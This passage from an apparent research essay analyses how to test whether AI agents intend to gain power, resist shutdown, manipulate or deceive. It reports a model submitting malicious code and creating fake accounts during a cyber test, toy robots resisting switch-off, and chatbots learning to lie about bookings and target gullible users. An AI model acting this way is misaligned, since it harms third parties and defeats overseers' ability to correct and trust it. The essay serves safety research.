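Tarsney uses random utility functions to represent an observer's ignorance and does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Thorstad's main objection to earlier proofs is about the step from random goals to the goals of real systems, and it is aimed at a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects rewards. If one state leads to more possible futures than another, it gives at least as much power under most ways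 of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself, so avoiding it is better under most shuffles.

Thorstad replies that we can learn little about any actual agent by counting shuffles. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to be a criminal. How likely an AI system is to have harmful goals likewise depends on how it learns values and what it learns them from, which the theorem doesn't model.

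A second example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. Dreamland contains more futures than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem most shuffles favour going there. The theorem's defenders then face a dilemma. If real agents would go, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer.

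This is a good argument against counting futures, and it also applies to the relabelled comparisons in Tarsney's table. It doesn't apply to the first two rows, because those results don't assume anything about which goals are common. When one set of lotteries contains another, no agent does worse with the larger set, whatever its goals. When the larger set also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, every agent that isn't indifferent to everything does better with it.

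But they also fall well short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad notes that power in this sense is equally useful for benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales. An agent can seek it without wanting to take it away from anyone. Tarsney agrees that an agent can gain power without disempowering others, and gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each could get any topping by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way.

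The intention test can show when disempowering others turns from a side effect into a means. In the original server example, the colleagues' shortage is a side effect. Now suppose that the colleagues can take their servers back, and do so half the time before the agent has finished. For an extra 0.5, the agent can lock them out of the pool. Its options are worth

- 6 if it makes no request,
- 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 7 if it only makes the request, and
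- 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 if it also locks out its colleagues.

The agent locks them out. If they were going to be locked out anyway, a simple request would be worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent intends the lockout. Its final goal has not changed, and it has no wish to harm anyone, but other people can now interfere. The argument for catastrophic power-seeking relies on something similar happening on a much larger scale, with human control as the interference. Whether this happens depends on how much the agent cares about the people it locks out. If it subtracted 2 for locking them out, the lockout would be worth 6.5, and the agent would make the simple request instead.

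### Testing for an intention to gain power

To apply the test, an investigator chooses a variable to represent the power, guarantees it under an alternative policy, and checks whether the agent still has a reason to act. Each step needs more care when the outcome is power than when it is something like a finished task.

The variable should describe the agent's abilities rather than list each of its resources. Tarsney's definition suggests grouping resources by the results they make possible, so that two passwords to the same system count as one ability.

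The alternative policy also has to use the power. In the server example, a hard task gets done automatically if the servers are there, but in practice an agent has to decide to use them. If the only alternative is a policy that makes no request and never checks for extra servers, guaranteeing the servers leaves its value at 6, and the agent appears to have no interest in them. The right comparison is with a policy that makes no request but uses any extra servers that are available, which is worth 10 with the guarantee.

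Guaranteeing an agent power differs from giving it some, because a guarantee fixes the variable whatever the agent decides. Suppose each block of servers an agent has adds 1 to its utility, and a request brings eight blocks but lowers its utility by 2. Making the request gives the agent a utility of 8 − 2 = 6. If the total is fixed at eight, making no request gives it 8, so it stops. If an experimenter instead gives the agent eight blocks and leaves the request system running, another request brings the total to sixteen and its utility to 14, so it carries on. An observer might wrongly conclude from the continued requests that the agent doesn't care about servers, when it is making them because it wants more.

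The reference set determines what the test can show about how much power an agent intends to have. In the earlier example with unreliable blocks, an agent that pays 0.008 per block takes eight. Comparing this policy with taking none shows that the agent wants servers. Testing whether it wants as many as eight requires a comparison with taking seven. If the eighth block were guaranteed, taking seven would be better than taking eight by the price of one block, so the agent intends to have the eighth.

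A second guarantee can help show whether the agent values power for its own sake. Ward and colleagues' coffee robot resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. Suppose fetching the coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility, resisting subtracts 1, and a robot that doesn't resist is switched off before it can fetch anything. Robot A cares only about coffee, while Robot B also gains 3 from staying on.

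| What will happen anyway | A resists | A does not resist | B resists | B does not resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Nobody switches the robot off | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Someone else brings the coffee | 9 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

Both robots stop resisting if nobody is going to switch them off, so both intend to stay on. If someone else is bringing the coffee, robot A accepts being switched off but robot B still resists. We can't distinguish them with an experiment that only guarantees that the robots stay on, although they need different remedies. Giving robot A's task to another machine would make robot A safe to switch off, but robot B would still resist.

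The second guarantee has limits too. A robot that gained only 0.5 from staying on would stop resisting once the coffee was on its way, because it would lose more than that by resisting. If a robot does keep resisting, the experiment shows that coffee was not its only reason, but not what the other reason is. It may be another task that nobody has thought of.

### Power held as insurance

Agents can hold power as a precaution, much as people buy fire insurance every year but hardly ever have a fire. Ward and colleagues' definition treats such cases oddly. The server agent requests servers in every run, but under the definition it intentionally causes itself to hold them only when the task proves hard. The less likely the agent is to need the servers, the less often its holding them counts as intended.

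Suppose only 1% of tasks are hard and the fee is 0.05. Requesting servers is worth 10 − 0.05 = 9.95, and not requesting them is worth 9.9, so the agent always requests them. In 99% of runs it finishes the task without needing the servers, and under the definition it does not intend to hold them in those runs. An auditor who examined 50 runs would have about a 61% chance of seeing no hard task (0.99⁵⁰). In that case, the agent would have unneeded servers in all 50 runs, but an auditor who judged each run separately would find no intention to hold them.

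This would be a serious mistake when investigating an AI system that collects passwords or makes copies of itself just in case. The agent could not tell the easy runs from the hard ones when it chose, so it must have had the same reason in all of them. We can fix the mistake by asking about policies instead of settings. For each thing the agent might observe before deciding, we list the settings compatible with that observation. If the agent intentionally causes itself to hold power in at least one of them, we say that it was aiming for power whenever it made that observation. The server agent observes nothing, so it is aiming to hold servers in every run. If it could see that a task was easy, it would not request servers for that task and would not be aiming for them.

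The version for settings identifies the cases in which the power served its purpose, while the version for policies identifies what the agent was trying to achieve. The two differ when an attempt fails. Ward and colleagues say that intent should not depend on success, and that their definition meets this requirement because it uses the agent's own model of the world. But in any given setting, the definition counts an outcome as intended only if it occurs there. If an agent tries to take over a server and fails, no takeover occurs in that setting, so the agent did not intentionally cause one there. The version for policies still counts the takeover as intended, because it occurs in the settings where the agent expected to succeed.

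The policy version is also easier to test, because an experimenter can guarantee servers in every run without knowing which tasks will be hard. This works as well as guaranteeing them only for hard tasks, provided that having servers never does any harm. Adding settings to the guarantee then never makes the alternative worse, so if guaranteeing servers in some settings makes the alternative as good as the request, guaranteeing them in all settings does too. Conversely, suppose the request is strictly better without a guarantee, but the full guarantee makes the alternative at least as good. Then some smallest set of settings is also enough, and the agent intends to hold servers in those settings.

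The condition matters when the agent has to pay to hold power. Suppose the agent in the original example pays the fee of 1 for having servers, not for requesting them. If the experimenter provides servers in every run regardless of requests, the agent always pays the fee, so requesting and not requesting are both worth 9 and it has no reason to change its behaviour. If the experimenter provides unrequested servers only for hard tasks, not requesting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, and the agent stops requesting them. An experimenter who can't target the hard tasks should therefore waive the fee.

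Whether an agent ever uses its power is a poor test of whether it intended to gain that power. Similarly, an agent that disables its off switch when nobody wants to switch it off may still have done so to avoid being shut down.

### A hacking incident and its replays

Experiments on language models have varied the circumstances in which a model might seek power or control, but changing the circumstances is not always the same as guaranteeing the outcome. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, shows the difference. In July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models that had access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of these runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting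 incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. According to the trade publication Cyber Daily, AISI explained that the challenge was misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The obvious interpretation is that Mythos 5 intended to gain control over someone else's software as a means of getting the flag, even though it never gained that control.

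Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. They edited a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the code, let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns with simulated responses, and recorded whether it attacked. They made up to 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Separately, they gave the model the edited summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

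After about four edits, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of bounds more than half the time, but even with all 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Neither change guarantees anything that the model might have been trying to get. The flag and control of the project were both as hard to get as before. The changes are like telling the agent in the server example how badly its colleagues need the servers. If the agent carries on, it may be indifferent to its colleagues or care about them less than about the task, but in either case we learn nothing about why it wants servers. The instruction not to attack changes what the model is allowed to do, and a model that obeys it may still want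 the flag just as much.

The replays do bear on Thorstad's question of how much harm an agent will accept for an instrumental gain. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will be as careless of human interests as the catastrophic argument requires, partly because language models understand morality well. As an illustration, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. Järviniemi and colleagues found that such answers can be a bad guide to behaviour. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the wording of the question, and only three of the models showed it clearly when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

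This weakens Thorstad's evidence more than it weakens the conclusion. The harm was small compared with the disempowerment of humanity, and a model that will attack one software project to pass a test might still refuse to do something worse. It's also unclear to what extent Mythos 5 believed there was a victim. It often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm.

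The same method could test for intention if the edits told the model that it already had what the attack was meant to achieve. One version of the summary would state that the model already had the flag. Another would state that it already controlled the project but had not yet found the flag. A third would add a statement of similar length about an irrelevant success, to check that the model was not just reacting to good news. If the model stopped attacking in the first two versions but not in the third, it was attacking to gain control as a means of getting the flag. If it kept attacking when it already had the flag, it had some other reason. The test assumes that the model would believe the edits.

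### A threat of replacement

Some experiments on self-preservation come closer to the intention test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The scenarios varied in whether the model was threatened with replacement, why the research was being done and how much autonomy the model had. The study found no confirmed case of sabotage.

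Comparing scenarios with and without a threat is a form of the guarantee. If nobody plans to replace the model, it will stay in use whether or not it sabotages anything, so a model that commits sabotage only under threat is acting at least partly to stay in use. However, a threat also makes the scenario more hostile and dramatic, and a model might react to that alone. A better comparison would keep the threat in both versions and add to one that the company has since cancelled the replacement. A third version could keep the replacement but add a promise that the new model will continue the old one's work. As with the coffee robots, this would help to distinguish a model that acts to survive from one that acts to keep its work going.

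No model committed sabotage, though, so there was no sabotage for the comparison to explain. A model that never sabotages research may have no wish to avoid replacement, or its wish may be too weak to outweigh its other reasons, like an agent that would welcome free servers but won't pay for them. It may also suspect that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Opus 5.5, one of the newer models in their replays, never attacked, since its reasoning more often mentioned that its alignment might be under evaluation. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters would have to reduce the downsides of sabotage or raise the stakes of replacement until some model acted, and then guarantee its survival to see whether it stopped.

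## Influence over people as an intended outcome

A system that deals with people can often do better by changing what they believe, want or do. In one example from *Agent Incentives*, an algorithm recommends posts to a user and earns a reward for each click. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make clicks easier to predict by changing the user's opinions. But posts influence the user's opinions, which influence clicks. Because the graph has a path from the decision through those opinions to utility, it admits a control incentive on them. If emotional people click more predictably, for example, the algorithm could gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

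By the same condition, the graph allows for an intention to change the user's opinions. We need the model's numerical values to find out whether a particular recommender has the incentive or the intention.

### A recommender that can create cravings

The recommender from the earlier sleeping-user example is simple enough to work through with numbers. Half of its users want comedy and half want drama, and this time the system can see each user's preference. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. To separate addiction from watching, we add a variable K, which is 1 if the content creates a craving. A user watches if the content matches their preference or if K = 1, and the system gets a reward of 1 for each user who watches.

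Always showing comedy is worth 0.5, while matching the user's preference and always showing addictive content are each worth 1. Ward and colleagues call the two optimal policies "helpful" and "manipulative", respectively.

There is no control incentive on K, because the incentive would have to appear under every optimal policy and it is absent under the helpful one. Under the manipulative policy, removing the craving lowers utility from 1 to 0, because addictive content matches nobody's preference. Under the helpful policy, adding a craving does not change utility, because the user was going to watch anyway.

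Now suppose training has produced a system that always shows addictive content. Compared with always showing comedy, it intends the craving in users who want drama, because always showing comedy would also be worth 1 if those users were going to have the craving anyway. Compared with always showing drama, it intends the craving in users who want comedy. But compared with matching content to what each user wants, it intends nothing, because matching is just as good even when the craving isn't guaranteed.

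The results change if matching content fails to hold the user's attention a tenth of the time, and they change again if addictive content also costs the system 0.2 in licence fees.

| Version | Value of matching | Value of always addictive | Control incentive on K? | Does the system intend the craving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching always works | 1 | 1 | No | If it shows addictive content, yes compared with always comedy, no compared with matching |
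| Matching fails a tenth of the time | 0.9 | 1 | Yes | Yes, even compared with matching |
| The same, with a licence fee of 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | No, it shows matching content |

In the second version, addictive content is the only optimal choice. Matching would lose a tenth of users. If those users were guaranteed to have the craving anyway, the value of matching would rise to 1, so the system intends the craving in exactly those cases. In the third version, a craving would raise the system's utility from 0.9 to 1 if creating it carried no penalty, but the penalty outweighs that gain.

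The first version would pass a check for control incentives, even though the trained system gives every user a craving. A more cautious check would test whether the craving matters under at least one optimal policy, or under the system's actual policy.

A claim that a system intended an outcome is incomplete unless it names the alternative the outcome is being compared with. In the first version, the system intends to create cravings when the alternative is losing half its audience, but not when the alternative is matching preferences, because it is indifferent between those two. That indifference may be bad enough, since the system had a harmless option that served its objective equally well, and a tiny penalty on addictive content would have made it switch.

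### From influence to manipulation

Manipulation involves more than intending to influence people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe it in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They use the control incentive to measure incentives, but argue that an incentive is not enough, because a system may lack the data, training or ability to act on it. An incentive is also unnecessary, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet.

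Intent is supposed to fill this gap by separating a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a harmful recommendation that a system tries once while exploring. But a system can intend to influence people without doing anything wrong. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

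Manipulation is covert, which separates it from more open kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them.

The intention test can also show whether the covertness is deliberate. Suppose the recommender could put a warning label on addictive content, and half of the users who saw the label would resist the craving. Addictive content is worth 1 without the label and 0.5 with it. If users stayed unaware even with the label, the labelled version would also be worth 1, so the system leaves the label off to keep them unaware. If the label had no effect on watching, their ignorance would be a side effect.

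The distinction between intended and accidental influence also has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act restricts "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes using incentives, intent and covertness to identify them. The recommender that is indifferent between matching and addiction would be a hard case for such a rule. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's account of manipulation, which would cover this recommender because it requires only that a manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it.

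### Deception

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as the kind of manipulation that works through false beliefs. Manipulation can also work through true beliefs, as when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes.

In 2023, Ward and three co-authors published a definition of deception that relies on intention. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* restates it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if

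- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes the proposition and it is false, and
- S does not believe it is true.

Belief is defined here by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed that the proposition is false. Suppose a booking assistant fails to book a flight but tells the customer that the flight is booked, and the customer gives it a high rating. If the high rating were guaranteed, admitting the failure would serve the assistant just as well, so it intentionally causes the rating. The customer falsely believes that the flight is booked, and the assistant doesn't act as though it is.

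An assistant that always reports success is harder to classify. Its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the booking went through, so on this account we cannot identify what it believes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* adapts the definition to algorithms and adds the condition that the algorithm would behave differently if the proposition were true. Under this condition, an assistant with no regard for the truth would not count as deceptive, although its customers would be just as misled.

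The definition does not require S to say anything false. The same paper describes a game character that guesses a player's motivation and then gives advice suited to a different one. In tests on language models playing the game, 95.8% of the character's deception relied on misdirection instead of made-up facts, so fact-checking would miss nearly all of it.

The paper assesses intent at the level of design, as its discussion of Cicero illustrates. Cicero is an AI agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Its developers wanted it to be largely honest and trained its dialogue on a truthful subset of games. But when Cicero planned to attack a player, a filter rejected messages that would have revealed the plan. The filter would have no purpose if the player were going to remain ignorant whatever Cicero wrote, so the reason for it is concealment, even though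 deception was not the aim of the project.

Conversely, a trained system can intend an outcome that its developers don't. The developers of a recommender may choose to reward watch time without thinking about cravings, and would have made the same choice if cravings were impossible. They therefore don't intend the cravings, though the system they train may. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that they are still responsible, because developers have a duty to understand what they build.

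### Language models trained on users' approval

Companies have begun to train language models on the reactions of ordinary users as well as the judgements of paid annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's replies. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would get one, and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

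They then compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts each. Giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and the chatbot's tone became more bubbly. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and when training put too much emphasis on hearts, the chatbot could repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

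Saying goodbye too often is harmless, but simulations have produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on ratings from simulated users. The model initially behaved well in almost every scenario, then learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. Although the scenarios look similar, the causal path from the harm to the rating differs between them.

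| Scenario | What the model learned to do | What determines the rating | Role of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it | Whether the reply supports the user's wish | The drug use is a side effect |
| A booking fails | Say that it succeeded | Whether the user thinks the booking worked | The false belief is a means |
| A user is unsure whether to do something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | Whether the user goes ahead and enjoys it | The harmful act is a means |

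In the first scenario, the user rates the reply before acting on it, so the causal graph has no path from the drug use to the rating. The model therefore cannot intend the drug use in Ward and colleagues' sense, even if it strongly recommends it. In the third scenario, the simulated user rates later replies more highly after taking the drug, so the model could intend to make the user take it. Williams and colleagues admit that this scenario is unrealistic.

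The model also learned whom to target. In one experiment, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging them to do harmful things, and their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from those of the original model.

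This selectivity suggests that approval was the reason for the encouragement, since the model offered it where it would win approval. But the model may simply have learned to respond to signs of gullibility. A direct test would tell the trained model that the user has already given the top rating and cannot change it. If it then gave the gullible users ordinary advice, approval would have been its reason. Guaranteeing top ratings during training would reveal less about the model. If training relies on differences between ratings, the encouragement would not develop, because every rating would be the same. That would show what the training process selects for, but not what the trained model is trying to achieve.

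Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning, and suggest that some of it could be evidence of intent in Ward and colleagues' sense. However, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, even in cases designed to make that argument difficult. They conclude that training distorts a model's reasoning towards whatever earned a reward. The model's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of what would make it change its behaviour.

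These users were simulated, and the models were small by current standards, although larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites more recent work by Shen and colleagues, who found that AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in everyday advice conversations. This shows that such influence can work, but the researchers gave the agents their hidden incentives, so it doesn't show that training on approval produces such incentives.

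Rewarding approval may not be the main source of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, in ordinary models. *Position* (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable result of such rewards, and notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each model, before and after the stage that trains on people's preferences between answers. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the score they had after it. The stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

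In one case, a model's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later training stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. A model that agrees with people because the example answers it was trained on did so is not agreeing in order to win approval, and would presumably keep agreeing if approval were guaranteed. These results don't contradict Williams and colleagues, who rewarded the approval of vulnerable users directly, but they mean that one can't infer an intention to please from flattery alone.

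### Rewarding predicted clicks

One response to a system that gains by influencing people is to block each harmful behaviour as it appears. Williams and colleagues tried this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. A booking assistant trained this way stopped lying about failed bookings, but it still had an incentive to get good ratings, so it learned to talk customers out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

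*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model of the user's preferences predicts how many clicks each post will get. The user's later opinions then have no path to the reward, so in this graph the recommender can have neither a control incentive on them nor an intention to change them. It still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that the user would like.

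Whether this design works depends on what the predictions measure. For the recommender that loses a tenth of its users when it matches their preferences, a prediction model trained on past viewing would learn that everyone watches addictive content and 90% watch matching content. The recommender would earn a reward of 1 for addictive content and 0.9 for matching content, so it would keep showing everyone addictive content. It would no longer intend the cravings, because the real cravings have no effect on its reward, but users would have just as many.

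*Agent Incentives* anticipates this problem and requires the model to predict what the *original* user would click, unaffected by earlier posts. It suggests training the model on posts shown one at a time. That would remove the influence of earlier posts, but the predictions would still include the effect of any craving that a post creates by itself. In the example, the designers need a prediction of what users would watch if the content created no craving. Addictive content would then be worth 0 and matching content 0.9, so the recommender would switch to matching content.

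Meta's chatbot is already trained on predicted rewards, since the hearts in its training come from a model rather than from the user it is talking to. It still changed its behaviour to attract more hearts. The model's input includes up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, so it predicts the reactions of people whom the chatbot's earlier replies have already affected.

Even a good prediction model makes the recommender less effective. In the example, the share of users who watch falls from 100% to 90%. If a fifth of users later change their preference for reasons unrelated to the recommender, a recommender that relies on the old preferences shows them the wrong genre, and the share falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The designers can retrain the prediction model on newer data, but that data will reflect any influence the recommender has had on its users in the meantime.

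### Path-specific objectives

Frozen predictions are one case of a more general method. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from "delicate state", meaning parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good reward for. Few people would want to write down which political beliefs a recommender should promote, so it is better if the recommender has no incentive to promote any.

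Their method rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate state. For each action the agent might take, the designers

1. choose a default action, or a default policy if there are several steps,
2. work out what the delicate state would be under that default, and
3. calculate the reward for the agent's action with the delicate state held at that value.

If the craving is the delicate state and comedy is the default, K is always 0 in this calculation, so addictive content is worth 0 and matching content 0.9. The new objective uses the same kind of nested counterfactual as the test for a control incentive, but uses it to prevent switching K from making a difference rather than to check whether it would.

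The resulting agent is indifferent to the delicate state and doesn't try to protect it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent would have to push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and gets 10. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it goes the long way and gets 1. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way and gets 10.

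A penalty for influencing people would work just as well here. But penalising a recommender for every change in a user's preferences would give it an incentive to prevent changes the user would have welcomed.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they were shown, and more loyal if they liked it. Treating preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. It did not stop the drift, because users' interests followed what they saw even when recommendations were random.

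The method therefore protects people only if the side effects of an agent with no incentive to change them are mild. Farquhar and colleagues call this property "stability", and say that nobody knows how to prove that a system has it. In their example, the content that most interests a user is also radicalising. A recommender whose only goal was to interest this user would radicalise them without intending to.

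Designers also face practical difficulties in drawing the causal graph, deciding which parts of a person's mind are delicate, and finding a way to observe them. Experiments alone can't measure effects that take more than one step, because nobody can show a user one series of posts and observe the opinions they would have formed after seeing a different series. To estimate these effects, designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

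### When the incentive goes but the intention stays

Farquhar and colleagues say one can interpret their method as creating an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate state. The graphical condition supports this interpretation, because under their method no path runs from the decision through the craving to utility.

The designers have to cut the path to rule out the intention, because removing the incentive in some other way may leave the intention in place. Suppose they improve their matching until it never fails. This turns the second version of the recommender into the first, and the control incentive on the craving disappears. But a system that has already learned to show addictive content gains nothing by stopping, and it still intends the craving when its behavior is compared with always showing comedy.

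The designers also have to cut the path through the craving in the model that the agent acts on. The game agent that learned to run to the end of the level was rewarded in training for collecting coins. In the same way, a recommender trained on a path-specific objective might learn to pursue watch time itself, because the two usually went together in training. The agent's own model would then still contain the path through the craving, even though the designers' graph doesn't.

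The path can also return when a company chooses between systems. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning can favour manipulative strategies even if no single round of training rewards them. Suppose a company trains several recommenders on predicted clicks and keeps the one that people watch most. If one of the prediction models happens to overrate addictive content, its recommender will reach 100% of users while the others reach 90%. The company will keep that recommender because of the cravings it causes, even though the recommender doesn't intend them.

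The simulation by Farquhar and colleagues included a selection step of this kind, in which copies of the best recommenders regularly replaced the worst. They applied the path-specific objective to that step, scoring each recommender as though it had not changed its users' preferences. A company comparing systems would have to do the same. A live test can't provide that score because it measures the reactions of users the system has already influenced.
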